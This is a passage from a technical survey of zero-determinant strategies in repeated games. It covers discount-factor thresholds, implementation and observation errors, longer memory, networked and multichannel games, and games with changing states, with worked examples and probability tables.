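$$v = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} x(t), \qquad Ec_i = V_i \cdot v.$$

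This sum always converges, as Ueda notes, so averages that never settle are no longer a problem.

The proof by counting switches needs one change. Let $w_t$ again be the probability that player $i$ plays action $j$ in round $t$, and write $p_0$ for $w_1$. Discounting the later round before subtracting gives

$$(\delta p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j})\cdot x(t) = \delta w_{t+1} - w_t.$$

Multiplying by $(1-\delta)\delta^{t-1}$ and adding up all rounds cancels everything except the first term:

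$$(\delta p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j})\cdot v = -(1-\delta)\,p_0.$$

Govaert and Cao prove this for groups. As δ approaches 1, the right side vanishes and Akin's identity returns. To enforce $\ell = 0$, player $i$ now needs

$$\delta p_{i,j} = \mu\,\ell(V_1,\dots,V_n,\mathbf{1}) + \xi_{i,j} - (1-\delta)\,p_0\,\mathbf{1}.$$

The first move matters because it carries a share $1-\delta$ of the total weight, and the player has on average only finitely many rounds to offset its effect.

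The right side of the formula must lie between 0 and δ. For positive $\mu$, this means

$$(1-\delta)(1-p_0) \le -\mu\ell^r \le 1-(1-\delta)p_0 \quad \text{after action } j,$$
$$(1-\delta)p_0 \le \mu\ell^r \le 1-(1-\delta)(1-p_0) \quad \text{after any other action.}$$

Without discounting, both lower limits are 0, and any small enough scale works if the signs are right. With discounting, too small a scale makes the player's reactions too weak to correct for the first round in time.

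### How short a game allows Ec₁ = 4

In Cheng's game with 2, 3 and 2 actions, player 2 holds player 1's average at 4 through action 1. Player 1's payoff is 4.5 to 8.5 points below the target after action 1 and 1 to 5 points above it after the other two actions. The four limits become

$$(1-\delta)(1-p_0) \le 4.5\mu, \quad (1-\delta)(1-p_0) \le 1-5\mu, \quad (1-\delta)p_0 \le \mu, \quad (1-\delta)p_0 \le 1-8.5\mu.$$

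The first two together allow at most $9/19$ and the last two at most $2/19$, both reached at $\mu = 2/19$. Adding these bounds gives $1-\delta \le 11/19$. The smallest workable δ is therefore $8/19$, about 0.42, with $p_0 = 2/11$, which corresponds to a game that lasts 1.73 rounds on average.

Other opening moves need more patience:

| Probability of opening with action 1 | Smallest δ | Expected number of rounds |
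|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/19 ≈ 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 2/11 | 8/19 ≈ 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 1/2 | 15/19 ≈ 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 17/19 ≈ 0.89 | 9.5 |

At the smallest δ, the formula gives these probabilities of taking action 1 next:

| Player 2's last action | Players 1 and 3 took 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

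If players 1 and 3 always take their first action and player 2 puts all remaining probability on action 2, player 1's expected payoff is 4.36 in the first round and between 3.4 and 3.6 in every later round. The average of these payoffs, weighted by the chance that each round happens, is exactly 4.

The twelve probabilities in this table do not depend on the target payoff. At δ = 8/19, player 2 can use them to hold player 1 at $5 - 5.5\,p_0$, which can be any value from −0.5 to 5, depending only on the opening move. Holding player 3 at 3 as well, with Cheng's assignment of the two relations to actions 1 and 2, raises the smallest possible δ to 11/19 (about 0.58). Player 2 must then open with the three actions in the proportions 3 : 4 : 5.

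### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found the thresholds for two players with two actions. Equalizers exist if and only if

$$\delta \ge \max\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{P-S}{R-S}\right),$$

which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs. At δ = 1/2 the only equalizer is (1, 0, 1/2, 0), and it holds the opponent at $1 + 2p_0$. Extortionate and generous strategies need a δ strictly above the same threshold.

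Which factors are available depends on how far above it δ lies. An extortioner has $\ell = 0$ after mutual defection, so the lower limit forces $p_0 = 0$: X must open with defection. By the same argument after mutual cooperation, a generous player must open with cooperation. For extortion with factor χ and the usual payoffs, the remaining limits reduce to

$$\delta \ge \frac{2\chi+3}{4\chi+1}.$$

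| δ | Expected number of rounds | Smallest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

Mild extortion takes longer than harsh extortion. After mutual cooperation, X falls short of the demanded relation by $2(\chi-1)$ points, and her chance of defecting next depends on the size of this shortfall. When $\chi$ is near 1, the shortfall is so small that she reacts too weakly to correct it within a few rounds. Generous strategies have the same limits.

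At χ = 1 the formula gives δ = 1, which is why no strategy enforces equal payoffs in a discounted game. Payoffs are equal after both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the two lower limits require $p_0 = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$ at once. Tit-for-tat, for example, falls 5 points behind a constant defector in the first round and no further afterwards, which leaves a gap of $5(1-\delta)$, or half a point a round at δ = 0.9.

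Ichinose and Masuda also settled which memory-one strategies can force the payoffs onto a line. They first required that an opponent who always cooperates and one who always defects land on the same line, whatever either does in the first round. The resulting equations factor into two cases. One is the family of zero-determinant strategies. Testing the other against two further opponents leaves only players who cooperate with the same probability in every round. Such a player enforces a line because the opponent's frequency of cooperation is all that still affects the two payoffs. A player who tosses a fair coin each round, for instance, enforces

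$$s_X - 2.25 = -\tfrac73\,(s_Y - 2.25).$$

The slope is negative, so an opponent who raises their own payoff lowers the coin-tosser's. The proof holds for every discount factor δ below 1, so the result extends by continuity to the game without discounting.

### Larger groups

For groups with two actions each, Govaert and Cao proved that discounting removes few relations altogether. A relation with slope below 1 and above $-1/(n-1)$ is enforceable for some δ under the same inequalities on the baseline as without discounting, provided that at least one of them is strict. The cost lies in how large δ has to be. In the public goods game, the threshold for extortionate and for generous strategies with slope $s$ is

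$$\delta = \frac{1-(1-s)\left(r-\frac rn\right)}{1-(1-s)\left(1-\frac rn\right)}.$$

With three players and $r = 1.6$ this gives:

| Slope | Extortion factor | Smallest δ | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 15.9 |

The first row is the extortion limit, where the player always free-rides and needs no future rounds at all.

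Discounting is harder on cooperation. A generous strategy is stable only if its slope is at least $(n-2)/(n-1)$, and high slopes need a high δ. Govaert and Cao combine the two conditions into

$$\delta \ge \frac{(n-r)(n-1)}{(n-1)^2 + r - 1}.$$

For $r = 2$, the expected number of rounds must be at least 3.4, 8.2 and 18.1 for groups of 5, 10 and 20, so the required length grows almost linearly with group size.

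In the $n$-player snowdrift game, everyone gets a benefit $b$ if anyone clears the road, and those who clear it split the cost $c$. Generous players can enforce any slope between 0 and 1, while extortioners can enforce only slopes of at least $1 - c/(b(n-1))$. With five players, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the minimum slope is 7/8, so the extortion factor is at most 8/7. Both kinds of strategy work only if the game is expected to last at least $n$ rounds, whatever the slope.

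### Mistakes

Hao, Rong and Zhou extended zero-determinant strategies to noisy games in *Extortion under uncertainty* (2015). Mamiya and Ichinose's *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) and *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) deal with players who misread each other's moves. For the undiscounted prisoner's dilemma, Akin's identity is enough to derive the main effects of errors.

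If X makes errors in carrying out her actions, doing the opposite of what she intends with probability $\varepsilon$, her actual chance of cooperating always lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The identity applies to these actual chances, so she can enforce a relation only if its four probabilities all lie in this range. Y's errors do not affect which relations she can enforce, since they only turn his strategy into another one.

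If X misreads Y's move with probability ε, while payoffs depend on the real moves, her chance of cooperating after each profile is a blend of what she would do after seeing C and after seeing D. She can then no longer react to Y as sharply as she likes. With the usual payoffs, the values at which she can still pin Y are:

| Error rate | X slips when acting | X misreads Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
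| 1% | 1.04 to 2.97 | 1.01 to 2.98 |
| 5% | 1.20 to 2.85 | 1.06 to 2.89 |
| 10% | 1.40 to 2.70 | 1.13 to 2.75 |

When X can misread Y's move, she can still pin Y's payoff, but she can no longer extort Y relative to the mutual-defection payoff. That would require her never to cooperate after mutual defection but sometimes to cooperate after exploiting Y, and she cannot do both if she can mistake one case for the other. For the same reason, she cannot enforce exactly equal payoffs or generosity measured from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, since both require her always to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

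X can still demand three times Y's surplus, but over a higher baseline, which must be at least 1.19 if she misreads 5% of his moves. She then loses the guarantee that made extortion safe, because when both players score below the baseline, her shortfall is three times his. Against a constant defector, she averages 0.97 and he averages 1.12.

### Remembering more rounds

One reason to study longer memories is that they help against errors. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2020) cites a strategy with two-round memory that combines tit-for-tat with its opposite and succeeds when players make mistakes. The paper extends the definition of zero-determinant strategies to players who remember two or more rounds.

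*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives a simple form of the extension, which compares a strategy with one that repeats the player's action from $k$ rounds ago instead of the last round. Over a long game, the player's current action and the action from $k$ rounds ago have the same frequency, so the player still enforces a linear payoff relation. Copying the opponent's move from two rounds ago equalizes average payoffs as tit-for-tat does, but more slowly. The total gap can reach 10 points instead of 5, because a constant defector exploits the copier twice before the copier responds. The paper generalizes generous tit-for-tat in the same way and shows that these strategies can sustain full cooperation.

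None of this enlarges the set of payoff lines. Longer memory does allow relations between payoffs in different rounds, which *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* illustrates with another extension of tit-for-tat. With a memory of two rounds, player 1 repeats the last move unless the players' moves differed. In that case player 1 switches to the opponent's move:

- for certain if the opponent had exploited player 1 in the round before;
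- with probability 1/2 if the players' moves had matched in the round before;
- never if player 1 had exploited the opponent in the round before.

The payoff gap then averages 0 when each round is weighted by 2, 1 or 0 according to these same cases. The players' unweighted average payoffs need not be equal, so player 1 controls the gap only after certain kinds of rounds.

### What a player could remember instead

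Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, showed that in two-player games, if a strategy with any length of memory makes a quantity $B$ average 0 against every opponent, then so does a strategy that looks back only one round. This strategy uses the opponent's last action and the probabilities with which the player chose their own last action, rather than the action itself. The player needs only two probability distributions over actions, one that keeps the expected $B$ at 0 or above whatever the opponent does, and one that keeps it at 0 or below.

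Let $f_+$ and $c_+$ be the lowest and highest expected $B$ under the upper mixture, and $f_-$ and $c_-$ those under the lower one. The pair works when

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{f_+ - c_-}{\max(c_+ - c_-,\ f_+ - f_-)},$$

and the best pair gives the smallest δ at which any strategy can enforce the relation. For $Ec_1 = 4$, player 2's actions 2 and 1 give $1 - 5.5/9.5 = 8/19$ again, and no mixture does better. The proof needs only opponents who follow fixed sequences of actions, which players 1 and 3 can do without coordinating during the game. So Cheng's formula, adapted to discounting, already reaches the limit here.

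X can sometimes manage with a lower δ by mixing her actions. Suppose $B$ is 4 or 1 when X takes action 1, depending on whether Y takes his first or second action, and −1 or 0 when X takes action 2. Using the two actions themselves, X needs δ ≥ 3/4. If she replaces action 1 with a fair coin toss between the two actions, δ = 2/3 is enough. At δ = 2/3, X starts with action 2 and switches between "take action 2" and "toss the coin" whenever Y has just taken his first action. If Y always takes his first action, the expected $B$ alternates between −1 and 1.5, and $-1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1.5 = 0$. X has to remember whether she tossed the coin, because the action profile does not show whether action 2 came from the toss.

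Dimou and McAvoy's result also covers strategies that control an expectation without being zero-determinant, such as random play in rock-paper-scissors. When $B$ is the sum of a part that depends on X's action and a part that depends on Y's, X can respond to Y's last action alone. The smallest δ is then the range of Y's part divided by the range of X's. In the donation game with gifts of 0, 1 or 2 units, pinning Y's payoff requires δ ≥ 2/6, and extorting him with factor 3 requires δ ≥ 12/20.

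Linear programming can find the smallest δ and a strategy that attains it in polynomial time. $B$ can also be a quantity other than a combination of payoffs, in which case fixing its average generally confines the payoffs to a region instead of a line.

### Payoffs that depend on something hidden

X can also be limited to enforcing inequalities when it cannot observe what determines Y's payoff. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) give each player in the prisoner's dilemma a private inclination to cooperate or defect, and reduce a player's payoff for acting against it. X has to react the same way whether or not Y has incurred this deduction, yet Y's payoff differs. No Press-Dyson vector can match such a payoff, and Liu and colleagues prove that zero-determinant strategies do not exist in this game.

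They show instead that X can keep a combination $\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma$ above or below 0 against every opponent if the costs of the two kinds of inconsistency differ enough. Such an inequality can cap Y's payoff. They argue that this gives X better control than a zero-determinant strategy, but the comparison depends on which inequality she can enforce. Their definition requires only that the three coefficients are not all 0, so every strategy satisfies it with $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. An inequality is useful only if it rules out payoffs that Y could otherwise reach.

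## 2020 to 2026: networks and games that change over time

In the games covered so far, everyone plays with everyone else, and the same actions give the same payoffs in every round. On a network, a player meets only some of the others, and in a game with several states, the same actions can give different payoffs from one round to the next. Zero-determinant strategies can still exist in both settings, but what they can control is more limited.

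### One opponent made of many neighbours

Szolnoki and Perc study how extortion spreads when neighbours switch strategies. Cheng and Li instead keep each player's strategy fixed. In their networked games, each player plays a symmetric two-player game with every neighbour, takes the same action against all neighbours in a round, and adds up the payoffs.

A ring of 1,000 players with two actions each has $2^{1000}$ profiles, but player $i$'s payoff depends only on player $i$'s own action and those of the neighbours. Cheng introduced the idea of treating all the neighbours as one "fictitious opponent", whose action is the number of neighbours who took each action. With $d$ neighbours and $k$ actions, this reduces the opponent's possible actions from $k^d$ to

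$$\frac{(k+d-1)!}{(k-1)!\,d!}.$$

With four neighbours and three actions, counting how many neighbours chose each action gives 15 possibilities instead of 81. With two actions and $d$ neighbours, there are $d+1$ possibilities, so a player needs $2(d+1)$ probabilities, the same saving as in group games.

Suppose player A has two neighbours in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Together the neighbours get 6, 8 or 10 points from A when A cooperates, depending on whether none, one or both of them defect. When A defects, they get 0, 1 or 2. The lowest joint payoff after cooperation is 6 and the highest after defection is 2, so A can pin the joint payoff at any value from 2 to 6. For a target of 4 with $\mu = -0.1$, the design formula gives these probabilities:

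| A's last action | Both neighbours cooperated | One cooperated | Neither cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Defect | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The network examples in Cheng and in Cheng and Li subtract the indicator vector $\xi$ instead of adding it, although their general formula has the right sign. With the wrong sign, no scale $\mu$ works for a target of 4, because the first probability would be $2\mu - 1$, which requires $\mu \ge \tfrac12$, and the third would be $6\mu - 1$, which requires $\mu \le \tfrac13$.

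The strategy in the table is equivalent to A picking one of the two neighbours at random and playing the equalizer (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) against that neighbour's last action. For example, if A and one neighbour cooperated and the other neighbour defected, A next cooperates with probability $\tfrac12(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6$.

Every two-player zero-determinant strategy extends to any number of neighbours, because the payoffs add up over the links. The converse also holds, because the worst case for player A is that all neighbours take the same worst action, so the sign test for $d$ neighbours is the test for a single neighbour multiplied by $d$. Cheng and Li leave for further study whether valid strategies exist on networks, but the two-player answer carries over unchanged for relations between a player's total payoff and the neighbours' joint payoff.

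It also rules out one of the paper's own examples, in which player $i$ on a ring tries to enforce $Ec_i - r = 0.5\,(Ec_{-i} - r)$, where $Ec_{-i}$ is the joint payoff of the two neighbours. With the usual payoffs, $Ec_i - 0.5\,Ec_{-i}$ is at least 3 if both neighbours always cooperate and at most 1 if both always defect, so no strategy can make it equal $0.5\,r$ in both cases, whatever $r$ is. The same argument works for every prisoner's dilemma, because the two bounds are $R$ and $P$, and $R > P$.

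### How far the control reaches

The size of the network does not matter for A, because Akin's identity depends only on A's own rule. The relation still holds even if A's neighbours respond to their other neighbours, who respond to theirs.

What A pins, however, is only the points that the neighbours get from A, and only their sum:

| A's two neighbours | How often A cooperates | What they get from A | A's average |
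|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 67% | 2 and 2 | 7.33 |
| One always cooperates, one always defects | 43% | 1.29 and 2.71 | 4.71 |
| Both always defect | 25% | 2 and 2 | 1.50 |

A's neighbour also plays with others, and A has no control over the payoffs from those games. Suppose B sits between A and C on a ring. If B always cooperates and C always defects, B gets at most 3 points a round in total. If B always defects and C always cooperates, B gets at least 6. A therefore has no strategy that keeps B's total at the same value in both cases.

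Cheng's 2021 paper concluded that a single player may be able to "challenge whole network", however large the network is. In 2023 Cheng and Li made a narrower claim, which is correct. They wrote that a player can manipulate what its immediate neighbours earn from it, but that this does not amount to manipulating the payoffs of the whole network. They added that this may be enough from the player's own point of view.

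A follow-up by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Design of zero-determinant strategies for homogeneous networked games with implementation errors*, adds players who sometimes carry out the wrong action. These errors shrink the range of payoffs a player can set on a network, as they do in a pair. If A makes an error in 5% of rounds, A can set the joint payoff of two neighbours only at values from 2.4 to 5.7, twice the range for one opponent.

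### Several games at once

A player who can treat each neighbour differently can play a separate two-player game on every link, so it does not need a fictitious opponent. Two players can also play several games with each other at once, which game theorists call a multichannel game. Nakamura and Ueda cite a study of how cooperation evolves in multichannel games and a 2026 study by Ueda of zero-determinant strategies in them.

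If a player's action is defined as the list of their moves in all the games, a multichannel game is an ordinary finite repeated game, and Ueda's existence theorem applies to the total payoffs. Combining games can make a relation possible that one of them alone rules out. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no zero-determinant strategy by itself, but if X and Y play it alongside the prisoner's dilemma, X can pin Y's total payoff at 2. When X cooperates, Y gets at least 3 in the dilemma and loses at most 1 in rock-paper-scissors, for a total of at least 2. When X defects, Y gets at most 1 in each game, for a total of at most 2.

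X can therefore hold Y's average total at 2, and at no other value. She can play rock in every round and switch her move in the dilemma with probability equal to a quarter of the gap between Y's last total and 2. If Y always cooperates and plays paper, his total is 4 when X cooperates and 1 when she defects. X then cooperates in a third of the rounds, and Y averages $\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 2$.

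### Games that move between states

In a game with several states, the payoffs depend on the current state as well as the actions. *Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (Palasciano, 2020) covers games with discount factor δ in which two players' actions determine the next state with certainty.

Let $U_s(x, y)$ be the quantity that X wants to fix, such as Y's payoff, when she takes $x$ and he takes $y$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. The highest and lowest averages that X can enforce from state $s$ onwards satisfy

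$$M_s = \max_x \min_y \bigl\{(1-\delta)\,U_s(x,y) + \delta M_{s'}\bigr\}, \qquad m_s = \min_x \max_y \bigl\{(1-\delta)\,U_s(x,y) + \delta m_{s'}\bigr\}.$$

With a single state, the limits are the highest floor and the lowest ceiling of X's actions. With several states, a computer can find the limits by starting from the widest possible range for every state and applying the equations repeatedly until the ranges stop changing. An action that attains one of these limits must also let X deliver some common value whatever Y does. If it doesn't, Palasciano's algorithm removes the action and starts again.

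Suppose, for example, that mutual cooperation puts the players in a good state for the next round, in which both get 1 point more than usual. This bonus depends only on the previous round's actions, so it effectively adds δ to the payoff for mutual cooperation. X can then pin Y's average at any value from 1 to $3+\delta$ if play starts in the ordinary state, and from $2-\delta$ to 4 if it starts in the good one.

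To see how X does this, take δ = 0.9 and the ordinary state, where the range is 1 to 3.9. If X opens by cooperating, her strategy must give Y an average of 3.9 counted from that round:

- If Y defects, he gets 5 at once, which leaves an average of $(3.9 - 0.1 \cdot 5)/0.9 = 3.78$ for the later rounds. X delivers it by cooperating next with probability 0.96, which is worth 3.9 to Y, and otherwise defecting, which is worth 1.
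- If Y cooperates, he gets 3, which leaves an average of 4. The good state allows exactly that if X cooperates for certain.

X can use this strategy whenever δ is at least 2/5. Without the bonus, δ must be at least 1/2, because Y's payoffs when X cooperates are further apart.

When X has two usable actions in every state, she needs to remember only the last round. But in some states, only one action may keep her target within reach. She cannot react there, so she has to remember what happened until she reaches a state where she can. Palasciano shows that if the longest chain of such states has length $L$, a memory of $L+1$ rounds is enough. The result covers strategies in which Y's current action has no effect on the expected total from that round on. It leaves out the strategies that sometimes work at a lower δ in Dimou and McAvoy's model because players mix their actions.

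### States that change at random

McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended zero-determinant strategies to games in which the next state can depend on chance. Akin's identity still holds, but each Press-Dyson vector now corresponds to an action-state pair. Each entry is the probability that the next round has this state and the player takes this action, minus 1 if the current round already has both. The player chooses only the probability of the action, because the rules of the game fix how the state changes. The sign test is therefore still necessary, but Nakamura and Ueda show that it is no longer sufficient.

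The test is still sufficient for a player who reacts to the last round's actions and state but not to the current state. Such a player can treat the environment as one more opponent whose action is the state, so the same two actions must pass the test in every state. The resulting strategy works however the states change.

Much of the recent work concerns a prisoner's dilemma with a better and a worse state, where defection typically leads to the worse one. Nakamura and Ueda list *Design of generalized zero-determinant strategies in time-variant game environment* (2026), by Wang, Zhang, Wang and Li, among these studies. A player can always enforce equal payoffs in such a game, because defectors never earn less than cooperators in either state.

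Tit-for-tat may not achieve this, however. Suppose rich rounds with the usual payoffs alternate with poor rounds in which every payoff is 40% as large. Y defects in every rich round and cooperates in every poor one. If X plays tit-for-tat, she falls 5 points behind Y in each rich round and regains 2 in the next, so she falls 3 points further behind every two rounds.

X can prevent this by reacting in proportion to the gap. After a round in which the players' actions differed, she always switches if the round was rich and switches with probability 0.4 if it was poor. Against the same opponent, she then cooperates in 40% of the rich rounds. She loses 2 points on average in a rich round and wins 2 in a poor one.

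### Taking turns at an advantage

In the periodic prisoner's dilemma, which Nakamura and Ueda take from McAvoy and colleagues, two games alternate and the players swap roles between them. Each game may favour one player, but the average payoffs over both form a prisoner's dilemma. Nakamura and Ueda know of no situation that fits the model exactly, but they compare it to baseball, in which the teams take turns on offence and defence.

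They ask when X can make the average payoffs equal. One of their numerical examples has average payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first game, the payoffs of X and Y are 5 and 1 after mutual cooperation, 2 and 0 after mutual defection, 1 and 4 if only Y defects, and 6 and −1 if only X does. In the second game, the roles are reversed. This strategy enforces equality:

| Last round's actions, X's first | X's lead in game 1 | X cooperates next, in game 2 | X's lead in game 2 | X cooperates next, in game 1 |
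|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| CD | −3 | 0 | −7 | 2/5 |
| DC | 7 | 5/7 | 3 | 1 |
| DD | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Two of the eight probabilities differ from those of tit-for-tat, and this changes the score when Y keeps repeating C, D, D, C, starting in game 2. If X plays tit-for-tat, her leads over the four rounds are −4, −3, −2 and 7, so she falls 2 points behind in each cycle. With the strategy in the table, she cooperates in the first of the four rounds with probability 5/7. Her average lead in that round is then −2, so her average leads over the cycle add up to 0.

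Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs only if X's leads after CC and DD in the first game have the same sum as her leads after CD and DC. Here the sums are 6 and 4, so tit-for-tat does not enforce equal payoffs. The condition does hold in the game that McAvoy and colleagues studied.

Nakamura and Ueda prove that X has a memory-one zero-determinant strategy that equalizes the payoffs if and only if either the leads after CC and DD both lie between those after CD and DC, as in the example, or the leads after CD and DC both lie between those after CC and DD. In both cases, one of X's actions gives X a larger lead than the other, whatever Y does.

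A small change to the example violates this condition. If mutual cooperation gives X and Y payoffs of 7 and −1 in the first game instead of 5 and 1, with the roles again reversed in the second, the average payoffs stay the same. X's lead after CC in the first game rises from 4 to 8, above her lead of 7 after DC, while her lead of 2 after DD still lies between −3 and 7. No memory-one strategy of this kind now exists. The sign test doesn't detect the problem, because X is never behind after defecting in game 1 and never ahead after cooperating in game 2.

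Nakamura and Ueda leave open whether remembering more rounds can help, and in this example it can. X always defects in game 1 and varies only her action in game 2. Over a round of game 2 and the following round of game 1, her lead over Y is between 0 and 10 points if she defected in game 2, and between −6 and 0 if she cooperated. In the next round of game 2, she switches from her previous action in that game with probability equal to a tenth of the size of that lead, and otherwise repeats it. Her probability of cooperating in game 2 therefore changes by exactly a tenth of the lead each time, so her expected total lead stays within 10 points of zero, apart from what she gains or loses in the first and last rounds. For example, if Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 10 out of 11 rounds of game 2 on average. She falls 1 point behind over each pair of rounds in which she cooperates in game 2,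 and gains 10 over each pair in which she defects there.
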